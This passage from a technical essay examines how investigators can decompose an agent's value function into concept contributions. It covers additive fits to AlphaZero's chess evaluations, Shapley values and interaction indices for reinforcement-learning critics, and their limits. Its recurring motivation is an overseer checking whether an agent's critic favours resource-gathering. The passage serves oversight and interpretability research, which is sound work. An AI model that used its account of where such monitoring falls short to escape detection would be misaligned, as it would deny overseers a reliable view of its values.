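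Under this rule, the sign of a component's contribution depends on how an investigator measures it. With the original values, adding the vegetable to nothing raises the score by 2, but removing it from the pair also raises the score, by 0.3. The vegetable's contribution is therefore 2 by the first test and −0.3 by the second. An evaluator that used Byrnes's weighted average could produce the same reversal. If an overseer removed "gains resources" from a very attractive plan and saw the score rise, they couldn't conclude that the agent disliked resources.

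People also seem to average the elements of an experience when they look back on it. According to *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation* (Mason, Ward and colleagues, 2026), their judgements often neglect how long the experience lasted, although the sum of its elements would usually summarise it better. In Cross and colleagues' auction, however, people paid nearly twice as much for two foods as for one, which is much closer to adding. Whether people add or average may therefore depend on the question as well as on who is answering it. The auction's straight-line formula does put the value of a $10 item and a $1 item together at $8.86, less than the $10 item alone, but noisy bids would produce that result too.

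Two monkeys with lesions to the ventromedial and medial orbitofrontal cortex had a weaker preference for the smaller meal, choosing both foods over the fruit alone more often than the four healthy monkeys did. They behaved much like the healthy monkeys on the other two kinds of choice. Filling all the monkeys up on vegetables made the choice easier for the healthy ones, but the difference between the groups remained, so difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain it. This tentatively suggests that the region helps to produce the averaged value, though only two monkeys had lesions.

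In scans of the healthy monkeys, activity in the same region depended on the difference in value between the options. It was higher when the chosen option was worth less or the rejected one was worth more, which is the opposite of the usual finding in humans. An investigator therefore can't assume that more activity in a valuation area means more value.

### Foods nobody has tasted

Byrnes uses additivity to explain how someone can like a plan they have never tried, such as eating a sandwich in a new café. Zhang and Coppin review a related experiment in which participants chose between unusual foods, such as tea jelly or an avocado and raspberry smoothie. They knew the ingredients but had never tasted them together. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex reflected the value of the food they chose, so the brain had somehow produced a value without direct experience of it.

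To find out how, the researchers used the fact that neurons usually respond less strongly when activated twice in a row. If imagining tea jelly activates the neurons that represent tea, the response to tea jelly should be weaker just after someone has thought about tea than after they have thought about avocado. This happened in the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. In the prefrontal area, thinking about tea also weakened the response to jelly alone, as if imagining the two together had linked them.

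Memory also seems to matter for valuing familiar foods. Zhang and Coppin report that people with damage to the hippocampus have difficulty choosing between foods they know, even though they compare numbers normally. Vaidya and Fellows add that such patients choose more slowly and less consistently.

The experiment on new foods supports the idea that people build an unfamiliar option from parts they remember, but it doesn't show how they get a value from those parts. They might add their liking for tea to their liking for jelly, or they might imagine how tea jelly would taste and judge that. The second method allows the ingredients to interact in any way, so someone who likes both peas and mousse may still be disgusted by the thought of pea mousse. The weaker responses don't distinguish the two methods, because they show only that the brain activates its representations of the ingredients,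 which both methods require.

People also seem to build a new food's value from its ingredients only at first. A second group tasted each new food once before the experiment, and their brains showed less sign of activating the ingredients. In the first group, the signs faded during the session as people repeatedly imagined the foods without tasting them. People may therefore store a value for the whole food fairly quickly, so a later change in how much they like tea need not change how much they like tea jelly. To test this, researchers could make people tired of tea before and after they become familiar with the jelly, and compare how much the price they would pay for the jelly falls each time.

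## Chess piece values recovered from AlphaZero's evaluation

Chess players have valued positions by adding up their parts since at least the 18th century. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. AlphaZero, a strong DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without being given these values. Its critic, which estimates how good a position is, can score any position researchers set up, so they can fit a weighted sum of human chess concepts to its scores and measure how closely the sum matches them.

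### From a bounded value to a sum

For each position, AlphaZero's neural network produces a probability for every move and a value v between −1 and 1. Training pushes v towards the results of the games it plays against itself, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.4 could mean a 50% chance of winning, 40% of drawing and 10% of losing. Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations and averages the values of the positions it reaches.

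A plain sum can't reproduce v. If a queen always added 0.9, a player who was two queens ahead would have a value of 1.8, which is impossible. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, therefore put the sum inside another function:

g = tanh(w₀ + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅)

Each d is the number of pieces of one type (pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens) that the player to move has, minus the opponent's number, and each w is a weight to fit. The tanh function is almost straight near 0 and flattens out towards −1 and 1. AlphaZero's network also ends with tanh, so the sum approximates the number that the network computes just before this last step. That number equals ½ log((1 + v)/(1 − v)). As with the Director of Airports' utility function, the score may be additive only after rescaling.

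Suppose a pawn has a weight of 0.2 (an invented figure) and a queen is worth 9.5 pawns, so its weight is 1.9. In a level position, an extra queen raises the expected result, g, from 0 to 0.956. A second extra queen raises it to 0.999. Each queen adds 1.9 to the sum, but the second adds only 0.043 to g.

Both scales are legitimate, but the search averages v. If one line of play always leaves the player a queen ahead, and another leaves them two queens ahead half the time and level the other half, the sums average 1.9 for both lines, but the values average 0.956 for the first and 0.4995 for the second. An investigator who reported only piece weights would miss that AlphaZero rates the first line much higher.

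### Piece values under different rules

Tomašev and colleagues used this formula to study how changes to the rules of chess affect the value of each piece. They trained a separate AlphaZero for each set of rules, had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move, and fitted the weights to the results. They then divided every weight by the pawn's.

| Rules | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
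|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| No castling | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns can also move backwards | 2.65 | 2.85 | 4.67 | 9.39 |
| Pawns can move two squares from anywhere (Torpedo) | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns can also move sideways | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

The classical values are close to the ones in textbooks. Letting pawns move sideways makes them stronger, so the queen's value measured in pawns falls by more than a third. Measured in knights, it rises slightly, from 3.1 to 3.3. An investigator who looked only at the queen's column could easily attribute the change to the queen instead of the pawn. The choice of unit matters here much as the choice of baseline did for the three-concept critic.

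Small differences in the table are less reliable. Tomašev and colleagues describe the values in classical chess, the no-castling version and the stalemate version as similar, although the rook's value ranges from 4.76 to 5.63. They also warn that AlphaZero's games don't capture the diversity of human play.

The king has no column because each side always has exactly one, so the difference in kings is always 0 and every weight fits the games equally well. Among human experts, the world champion Emanuel Lasker gave the king a value of 4, while Bobby Fischer treated its value as infinite.

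### How the weights change during training

These weights were fitted to the results of AlphaZero's games rather than to its critic, v. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to v, using copies of the network saved at different points in training. As training went on, the weights moved towards the usual piece values.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also fitted v to broader concepts, such as material (the total value of the pieces), mobility and king safety. Material gained weight first in training, and mobility and king safety gained it later, so a weight measured early would have been a poor guide to the finished critic.

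A sum of piece counts has no term for pieces that are worth more together, such as a pair of bishops. Even if adding such a term to the regression hardly improved the fit, the interaction could still have a large effect on AlphaZero's evaluation of the positions where it occurs.

### How much a sum explains

The usual measure of such a fit is r², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula accounts for:

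r² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the scores)

If the formula includes every relevant concept and has no interaction terms, then 1 − r² measures how far the critic is from additive. For example, the best additive fit to the three-concept critic, with all eight plans equally common, is

7T + 2O + 3R − 1.5

The variance of the eight scores is 17.75 and the average squared error is 2.25, so r² is 87%. Despite this high r², the weight of 3 for resources is wrong for every plan, because resources always add either 6 or 0.

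The figure also depends on which plans the investigator collects. If 90% of them finish the task, and the other two concepts are still present half the time, the best weight for resources rises to 5.4 and r² rises to 94%. The critic is the same, but the sample contains fewer plans in which the interaction shows.

A low r² is also ambiguous, because the formula may be missing a concept rather than an interaction between concepts. A sum of piece counts leaves out king safety, for example, and no list of human concepts can be guaranteed to be complete. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. The researchers taught some of these to four top grandmasters. A regression on human concepts would treat the effect of such a concept as error.

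Much of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* measures how well a simple formula can predict human chess concepts from the activity inside AlphaZero's network. These results don't show whether the network's evaluation is a sum of separate contributions, because a network could carry information about the concepts either way.

### The same bishop in two positions

More recently, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) have tried to predict what one piece is worth in one position. In *PAWN*, they define a piece's value as the chess program Stockfish's evaluation of the position, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), minus its evaluation with that piece removed. They take this definition from *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025). They calculated about 12 million of these values from 7,656 grandmaster games, then trained neural networks to predict them.

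One kind of network received only the type, colour and square of the piece. It valued a black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns wherever the other pieces stood. The other kind also received a compressed description of the whole board. It valued the bishop at 453 centipawns in a position where white pawns blocked its diagonal, and at 950 in another where the diagonal was open and the bishop was helping with an attack.

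No single weight for a bishop on g7 can match both predictions. Centipawns have no upper limit, so the ceiling on v is not a factor. As in the three-concept critic, removal also counts interactions more than once. If an attack needs both a bishop and a knight, removal credits each piece with the value of the whole attack.

On games the networks hadn't trained on, the average error was 78 centipawns without the board description and 65 with it, a reduction of 16%, so context helps to predict a piece's value. But the remaining error is about two-thirds of a pawn, and it is unclear how much of that comes from interactions the network failed to learn. The network with the board description had an error of only 53 centipawns on the games it had trained on.

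### A term for the bishop pair

An investigator who suspects a particular interaction can add it to the regression. Most players think two bishops are worth more than twice as much as one, because each bishop can reach only half the squares and a pair covers both halves. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has published several sets of piece values, includes the pair as a separate feature. The formula for AlphaZero would become

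g = tanh(sum of piece terms + c(b − b′))

where b is 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise, b′ is the same for the opponent, and c is the new weight.

A common estimate of the bonus for having both bishops is half a pawn. If a bishop is otherwise worth 3.33 pawns, a player's first bishop adds 3.33 and the second adds 3.83. A regression without a term for the pair gives both bishops the same value, which is 3.58 if having no bishops, one and two are equally common.

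Leaving out the half-pawn bonus for the bishop pair hardly affects r². Suppose exactly one side has the pair in 20% of positions, White and Black equally often. The bonus then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.05. If evaluations have a standard deviation of 2 pawns, the bonus accounts for about 1% of their variance of 4. A term for the pair could therefore add almost nothing to the fit even if AlphaZero's critic gave the bishop pair as large a bonus as people do.

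How much data the extra term needs depends mostly on how often the combination occurs. If it makes a difference in a fraction q of positions, and the rest of the formula leaves unexplained variation with standard deviation σ, then estimating c with a standard error of s takes roughly

N = σ² / (s²q)

positions, provided that the new term isn't closely correlated with the others. With σ at 1.5 pawns and s at 0.1, the bishop pair needs about 1,100 positions. A combination that occurs in one position in a thousand needs 225,000. Positions from the same game resemble each other, so the real requirement is higher.

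The number of possible terms also grows quickly. Five piece types give only 15 products, counting each type with itself. But the bishop on g7 shows that squares matter, and there are 608 ways to put one non-king piece on a square it can legally occupy, which form about 182,000 possible pairs. Tang and colleagues' 7,656 games contain 533,540 different positions, or about three for each pair, and many pairs would rarely appear. Their network avoids this problem by learning a compressed description of the board. It gives a better prediction, but its weights don't correspond to named combinations, so the investigator has a second network to interpret.

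### What a fitted weight describes

Suppose a regression on v gives a bishop 3.33 pawns. This value summarizes how AlphaZero's score tends to vary with the number of bishops in the fitted positions. An investigator can test it by predicting the scores of new positions, preferably from a different source, since the source seems to matter. Tang and colleagues' better network had an average error of 65 centipawns on slow games between grandmasters. When they trained and tested the same design on Magnus Carlsen's games, which include fast online games with stranger positions, the error was 73 centipawns.

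Piece values can summarize the evaluation well even if the network doesn't contain a number for bishops and add it to a total. Players with more pieces usually have more mobility too, so a critic that responds to mobility could still produce sensible piece weights. Studies that look inside chess networks face the same difficulty. Pálsson (2024), in *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, found only a moderate correlation between how well researchers could detect a concept in a network and how important the concept was to its output.

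An investigator has to change something inside the critic to settle what it computes. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) breaks a network's activity into features that human players can try to interpret, including some it calls value features. If one of these tracked a player's bishops, the investigator could suppress it without changing the board. If the critic were additive, its score, measured before the final tanh, would then fall by the same amount in every position. If the score fell much more when the diagonals were open than when they were blocked, the feature would be feeding into an interaction.

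Stockfish's older evaluation function was written by hand, so an investigator could check these methods by applying them to it and comparing the recovered weights with the ones in the code. Pálsson's thesis finds differences between the concepts in that function and those in the neural network that replaced it.

Even a correct account of the computation wouldn't show how much a bishop helps a player win, because AlphaZero's critic predicts the results of AlphaZero's own play, and those predictions can be far from the truth about a position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines another self-taught chess network on puzzles that have a winning move. On the puzzles the network solved, its critic gave an average win probability of 63.0%. On a group where the network chose the wrong move, the average was 21.6%, although the positions were just as winnable. Yet the critic preferred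 the position after the winning move in 97.0% of that second group.

These figures are consistent because the value of a position is an average over the moves the network might play. If it plays the winning move 10% of the time, and its chances are 95% after that move and 14% after the others, the average is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 22%. A critic could likewise give a bishop a low weight because the player it evaluates rarely uses the bishop well.

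Tomašev and colleagues' piece values come from game results, so they look more like facts about winning. But a player who is a bishop ahead has often got there by playing well, and may have other advantages that a piece count leaves out. A cleaner experiment would remove a bishop from a random half of a large set of positions and have strong programs play all of them to the end. The difference in results between the two halves would show what the bishop was worth to those programs. Weaker players might well produce a different number.

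## Shapley values for an agent's value function in small games

The piece values for AlphaZero summarise its evaluations of many positions. Researchers often divide the score of a single position or plan using a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants.

Imagine that people join the project one at a time, and each receives the increase that follows their arrival. What someone receives then depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over every possible order of arrival. With n people, person i gets

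φᵢ = Σ w(C) × (v(C with i) − v(C)), where w(C) = |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every group C that excludes i. Here |C| is the number of people in C, and v(C) is what C produces by itself. The weight w(C) is the fraction of arrival orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

For the three-concept critic, 4T + 2O + 6TR, the concepts replace the people, and v is the score of a plan that contains a given set of them. The concepts can be added to the plan in six orders.

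| Order of arrival | T adds | O adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, O, R | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| T, R, O | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| O, T, R | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| O, R, T | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| R, T, O | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| R, O, T | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 7 | 2 | 3 |

Every row sums to 12, so the averages do too. Each average is halfway between the value lost by removing that concept from the full plan (10, 2 and 6) and the value gained by adding it to the empty one (4, 2 and 0).

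The best additive fit to this critic, 7T + 2O + 3R − 1.5, has weights equal to the Shapley values, but only because the critic's one interaction involves a pair. If a bonus required three concepts together, the Shapley value would give each concept a third of it. The fit, with all plans equally common, would give each a quarter, so the three weights would add up to only three quarters of the bonus. Game theorists call the fit's weights Banzhaf values.

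### Why each concept gets half of the interaction

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) bases its use of the rule on four axioms. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four.

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the full plan's score minus the empty plan's.
- Linearity: if one score is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs.
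- Symmetry: two concepts that would add equal amounts to every group get equal shares.
- Nullity: a concept that would add nothing to any group gets nothing.

Linearity lets us divide 4T, 2O and 6TR separately. Nullity and efficiency then give all of 4T to T and all of 2O to O. In the term 6TR, neither T nor R adds anything without the other, so symmetry gives each of them 3.

The axiom requires this equal split, but nothing in the critic does. An investigator might argue that resources are only useful once there is a task, and count only the orders in which T arrives before R, which gives shares of 4, 2 and 6. Counting only the orders in which R arrives first gives 10, 2 and 0. Both divisions sum to 12. The 3 points credited to resources are therefore half of an interaction that is split equally by convention.

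Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. Giving every concept an equal share of the total would satisfy efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but a fourth concept that had no effect on the score would then receive 3 of the 12 points.

### Keeping the interaction visible

The economist John Harsanyi described a way to report interactions before dividing them. He defined a group's dividend as its score minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. T has a dividend of 4, O has 2 and R has 0. The pair T-and-R scores 10, so its dividend is 10 − 4 − 0 = 6. The other two pairs and the full set have dividends of 0.

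The formula 4T + 2O + 6TR is therefore a list of the critic's dividends, measured from the empty plan. To get the Shapley values, we divide each dividend equally among the members of its group, which loses information. Suppose another critic computes 4T + 2O − 3R + 6TR. Resources lower its score by 3 when the plan doesn't finish the task and raise it by 3 when it does. In the full plan, the Shapley value of resources is −3 plus half of 6, which is 0, the same as if they had no effect. The separate dividends of −3 and 6 show that the effect of resources depends on whether the plan finishes the task.

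With 20 concepts there are more than a million dividends, so investigators often report only an interaction index for each of the 190 pairs. For concepts i and j, the calculation starts with the extra amount that i adds when j is also present:

v(C with i and j) − v(C with i) − v(C with j) + v(C)

The Shapley interaction index for two concepts measures how much more they add to a group's value together than separately, averaged over all groups C of the other concepts. The weights are |C|! (n − |C| − 2)! / (n − 1)!, where n is the total number of concepts. For T and R, the extra value is 10 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 6 without O and 12 − 6 − 2 + 2 = 6 with O, so the index is 6. The other two pairs each have an index of 0.

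A pairwise index can still obscure larger interactions. If the critic gave a further 3 points to plans with all three concepts, the Shapley values would become 8, 3 and 4. The index for T and R would rise to 7.5, and the indices for the other two pairs would each rise to 1.5. The 7.5 alone doesn't show that some of those points depend on the plan also pleasing the overseer.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

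Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that the Shapley values several researchers had already computed for agents' value functions were easy to misread. In one of their examples, an agent walks on a two-by-two grid with the goal just beyond the top row. The agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal, and the best move is always north. It therefore earns a total of 8 points when it starts in the bottom row and 9 when it starts in the top row.

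Suppose the agent is in the bottom-left square, where x = 1 and y = 1. If all four squares are equally likely, someone who knows only some of the coordinates would predict the following returns.

| Known | Predicted return | Return the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8 |
| x only | 8.5 | 8 |
| y only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Learning y lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not x is already known, so y has a Shapley value of −0.5 and x has 0. But an agent that couldn't see y would still go north and earn 8. Both coordinates have a Shapley value of 0 for the reward the agent earns.

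The −0.5 correctly describes the critic, because the bottom row is farther from the goal. The mistake would be to conclude that seeing y makes the agent do worse.

In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues separate three quantities that an investigator might divide among features. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action. The outcome is the return the agent gets, and the prediction is an estimate of that return, such as a critic's score. To find how a missing feature affects the outcome, they let the agent act on partial information in the state they are studying and follow its normal policy everywhere else.

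They illustrate the difference with a self-driving car that passes two junctions, each with a sign showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction the car turns right, although the route to the left is equally short. At the second it turns left, where turning right would take it off the map. The direction and the distance have equal shares.

| Quantity to divide | First junction | Second junction |
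|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn the car takes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Return the car gets | 0 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

Either feature tells the car which junction it has reached. Together, the two features raise the probability of the correct turn from 0.5, without the sign, to 1. At the first junction this makes no difference to the return, which is 8 either way. At the second, guessing would earn 9 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 4, so the sign is worth 5 points. The predicted returns are 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second, each half a point from the average of 8.5.

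In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, and a draw is worth 0. Every state it visits therefore has a value of 0, and every square has a Shapley value of 0 for the prediction, even when the agent must block the opponent's line immediately or lose. When Beechey and colleagues divided the outcome among the squares instead, the opponent's two marks had the largest shares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block.

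Shapley values for an outcome measure how much knowing each feature changes the agent's expected return. If we divided the outcome of the resource-gathering plan, the share for resources would show how much worse the agent would do if it couldn't tell whether it had them. An agent may need to know whether it has resources without wanting more of them. Knowing a feature can even lower the return. In another small grid, the agent is in a square where the best move is north, and it would go north six times out of seven without knowing where it was. If it learns only its row, it goes north two times out of three, because the best move in the other square it visits in that row is east. Its expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, and the row gets a share of −0.17, which doesn't mean that the agent dislikes the row.

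To find out what a critic values, an investigator should use Shapley values to divide its prediction into shares. According to the 2023 paper, such shares have no relation to behaviour, which seems too strong. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, an agent can re-roll either or both of two dice and needs a total of at least 10. When the dice show 3 and 6, their shares of the predicted return are −0.22 and 0.23. The best policy keeps fives and sixes, and in every state a die has a negative share exactly when that policy re-rolls it.

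### Two ways to average over missing features

The shares of 7, 2 and 3 use the empty plan as the baseline. For the grid and the road signs, the baseline was an average instead, because a state always has some coordinates. If each of the three concepts were independently present in half of all plans, the average score would be 4.5, and the shares of the full plan relative to that average would be 4.25, 1 and 2.25. These add up to 7.5, the full plan's score minus the average.

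When features are correlated, conditional and independent averaging give different results. Conditional averaging uses only states that share the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them, while independent averaging draws the missing features from their overall distribution.

Suppose a critic gives a plan 10 points for finishing the task and none for gaining resources. Half of all plans finish the task, and 90% of those also gain resources, compared with 10% of the others. A plan that does both scores 10, and we want to divide that score between finishing the task and gaining resources.

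| Known | Conditional average | Independent average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 |
| Task only | 10 | 10 |
| Resources only | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

With conditional averaging, resources get half of 9 − 5 plus half of 10 − 10, which is 2 points, and the task gets 3. Resources don't affect the critic's output, but they receive 2 points because they are a sign that the plan finishes the task. With independent averaging, the task gets 5 and resources get 0.

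Beechey and colleagues cite researchers who favour independent averaging for this reason, but mainly use conditional averages themselves. They reply that neural networks rarely ignore a feature completely. They also object that independent averaging can create impossible states, where an agent's response is hard to interpret. A critic's score for a plan unlike any in its training data is hard to interpret for the same reason.

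Conditional averaging can also hide large differences between critics, so the reply about neural networks doesn't settle the matter. The three critics described earlier learned from plans in which finishing the task and gaining resources always went together, and they gave the two concepts 5 and 5, 10 and 0, and 0 and 10 points. If half of all plans have both concepts and half have neither, conditional averaging gives shares of 2.5 and 2.5 for all three critics, because knowing whether a plan has one concept reveals whether it has the other. Independent averaging gives 2.5 and 2.5, 5 and 0, and 0 and 5. An overseer could see only from the independent averages that one of these agents scores resources highly even without a finished task. But independent averaging relies on the critics' scores for plans with only one of the concepts, and none of the critics saw such plans in training.

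An investigator also cannot find out how much value a critic assigns to a concept in general by averaging the concept's conditional shares over all the states an agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always 0 for predictions. In the two-by-two grid, for example, y has a share of −0.5 in the bottom row and 0.5 in the top row. The shares measure departures from the average, which cancel out. Averaging only over plans that contain the concept would avoid the cancellation, but the result would depend on how common those plans are.

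### The cost, and ways to reduce it

The formula requires v for all 2ⁿ groups of n features, and each v may itself be an average over thousands of states. Beechey and colleagues treat a four-by-four version of Minesweeper as about the largest game for which Shapley values can be calculated exactly. It has 16 features, which form 65,536 groups, and about 175,000 states.

Investigators can estimate a concept's Shapley value by averaging its contribution over a random sample of orders. In the three-concept critic, resources add 0 or 6 with equal probability, so their contribution has a standard deviation of 3, and 900 random orders would estimate their Shapley value with a standard error of 0.1. For a plan with 20 concepts whose contributions vary as much, 900 orders take about 18,000 scores, compared with about a million to score every combination of concepts. But investigators have to repeat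 the work for each new plan and whenever the critic changes.

Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this repetition by training neural networks to produce the shares. Their method, FastSVERL, first trains a network to predict the critic's score when some features are hidden. States with different scores can have the same visible features, and the network minimises its squared error by predicting their average score, which is the conditional average that the formula needs. A second network takes a state and outputs one share per feature. It is trained on random groups of features to make the shares in each group add up as closely as possible to the group's v minus the baseline. With the right weights on the groups, the Shapley values are the best solution to this problem. A final correction makes the shares add up to the exact total.

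They tested the method on a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate the true shares. The average squared error of the outcome shares fell below 0.01. A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would matter for shares as small as those in the road-sign example. The second network's errors were larger when it learned from the first network's estimates instead of exact values.

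FastSVERL also ran on versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states. Both networks settled after roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million training updates, and the number hardly grew with the size of the game. Nobody can calculate the true shares for these games, and stable training is not evidence that the estimated shares are accurate, because the second network could be fitting the first one's mistakes. In the one position that Beechey and Şimşek show, the shares look sensible. Recent guesses that identify the code strongly influence the agent's next move, while empty rows have almost no effect.

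A variant leaves out the first network and uses the score of one randomly chosen matching state in place of each average. In the small game, this halved the training time and was as accurate as learning from exact values. But it requires a way to sample states that match the known features, which is hard when there are billions of them.

Beechey and Şimşek also updated the shares while an agent was still learning. With one or two updates to the explaining networks per agent update, the error jumped when the agent suddenly improved, but with ten or fifty it stayed fairly low. Monitoring a changing critic may therefore take much more computing for the explanation than for the critic's own updates.

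In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) studied agents that play Atari games from screen images. A neural network reduced each set of images to 16 numbers, and they calculated how much each number contributed to the agent's choice of action, not to a critic's score. They also trained simple models to copy the agents. On Ms. Pac-Man, decision trees achieved almost exactly the same return as two of the agents, while linear regression achieved only 64.3% and 41.9% of those agents' returns. The third agent always repeated a single action, so copying it was trivial.

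These results don't test the Shapley values, because the simple models learned from the agents' states and actions without using the Shapley values. Qian and colleagues don't report any measure of how accurate the values are. One of their formulas averages the actions, which Beechey and colleagues warned against in 2023 for games with a fixed list of moves. For example, averaging actions 6 and 8 gives action 7, which is a different move.

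The 16 numbers also have no known meaning, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge. An overseer who learns that feature 13 has a large share still can't tell whether the agent is responding to pellets or ghosts. When they used a lunar-landing game whose eight features are physical quantities, vertical speed had the largest share for all three agents, which makes intuitive sense for a landing task.

### Questions that the shares can't answer

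*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, any attribution method that is linear and complete (another word for efficient) can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves. Shapley values are one such method. Another is integrated gradients, which adds up a score's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline. The result applies to common tasks such as describing how a model responds to small changes and finding features that it should not be using.

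A simple example, much weaker than the theorem, shows how this can happen. With the empty plan as baseline, the critics 4T + 2O + 6TR and 7T + 2O + 3R both score the full plan at 12 and give shares of 7 to T, 2 to O and 3 to R. An overseer may want to know whether gaining resources (R) would make a plan more attractive if it didn't finish the task (T). It would for the second critic but not for the first, and an overseer who sees only the shares can't tell which critic is in use.

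Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to complete it. Here the overseer needs only two scores from each critic for a plan that pleases the overseer, one with resources and one without. The first critic gives 2 in both cases, while the second gives 5 with resources and 2 without. Comparing these scores answers the question directly and takes less computation than calculating the shares.

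The theorem describes what can happen across a flexible class of models, and a particular critic may not have the problems it describes. If an investigator has separate evidence that a critic is nearly additive, its shares will predict the effects of adding and removing concepts quite well. But collecting that evidence means testing combinations of concepts, and those tests may already be enough to answer the overseer's question.

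Beechey and colleagues say that Shapley values do not reveal causes or an agent's internal reasoning, and that people should use them to form hypotheses and then test those. In one Minesweeper position, unopened squares with mines had negative Shapley values for the outcome. A natural explanation is that seeing that a square is unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by computing Shapley values for the probability of opening each square, and found that seeing it was unopened did raise that probability.

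Beechey and colleagues' own earlier work shows why such checks are necessary. In their 2023 paper, they explained at some length why the taxi's y coordinate mattered more than its x coordinate in a game where a taxi collects a passenger. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates. Their explanation had seemed plausible because it considered only some of the groups of features that go into the average.

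### When the players are concepts

In all of these games, the players are entries in a list that the agent receives. A concept such as "gains computing resources" is not, so to calculate v for a group of concepts, an investigator first needs a way to detect each concept in a thought and remove it while leaving the others in place. The investigator could ask the agent's world model for a similar plan without the concept, or edit the activity that represents it. It would be easier to label many plans by their concepts and average the critic's scores over those that match the group, but this conditional averaging would give credit to concepts that merely accompany valuable ones.

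Concepts can also overlap, and the shares depend on how finely the investigator divides them. Suppose we replace R in the three-concept critic with two concepts that both occur in the full plan, "gains computing power" and "gains money". The 6-point bonus for a finished task might require both, or either might be enough.

| How the critic gives the 6-point bonus | Task | Pleasing the overseer | Computing power | Money | Both resources |
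|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept for all resources | 7 | 2 | – | – | 3 |
| Requires both kinds | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Requires at least one kind | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The full plan scores 12 in every row, and losing all its resources would always lower its score by 6 points. Yet the total share for resources ranges from 2 to 4. Beechey and colleagues mention groupShapley, a method that treats several features as one player. Grouping computing power with money would restore the share of 3 in both cases, but the investigator has to decide which concepts belong together before looking at the results.

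Composite concepts are harder to treat as players. If "finishes the task and gains resources" is a player with its own value of 6, the critic becomes additive, and the shares are 4 for the task, 2 for pleasing the overseer, 0 for resources and 6 for the composite. But the formula then requires a score for a plan that has the composite without the task, which is a contradiction. The investigator must either leave out such groups, which changes the rule, or set the composite's representation directly and accept whatever score the critic produces.

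Some concepts also cause others. A plan may finish its task only because it gains computing power first, so removing the computing power could remove the finished task as well. An investigator can hold the task fixed to learn how the critic scores the two concepts, or let the world model work out the consequences to learn how much worse the plan would be. The second method gives computing power credit for the task it makes possible. Beechey and colleagues point to a version of Shapley values that takes known causal relations into account and gives more credit to causes. Using it here would require a reliable causal model of the agent's own plans.

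Unlike a list of state features, which includes everything the critic receives, a list of concepts probably leaves something out. Suppose a plan scores 12, but plans with the same three concepts average 11. Shares computed from averages would add up to only 11, and the remaining point would come from something unlisted. Adding a player called "everything else" makes the total correct, but this player also receives a share of every interaction between the missing concepts and the listed ones. If its share is large, that would be a reason to distrust the other shares.

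## Gradient attribution on a CoinRun agent's value function

An agent that plays a game from screen images receives thousands of pixel values, so an investigator has to find concepts inside its network before dividing the score among them. In "Understanding RL Vision" (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues tried to do both for the critic of such an agent.

The agent played CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a simple platform game in which the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. A level ends when the character hits an obstacle, collects the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates each level from a random seed, so new levels are always available.

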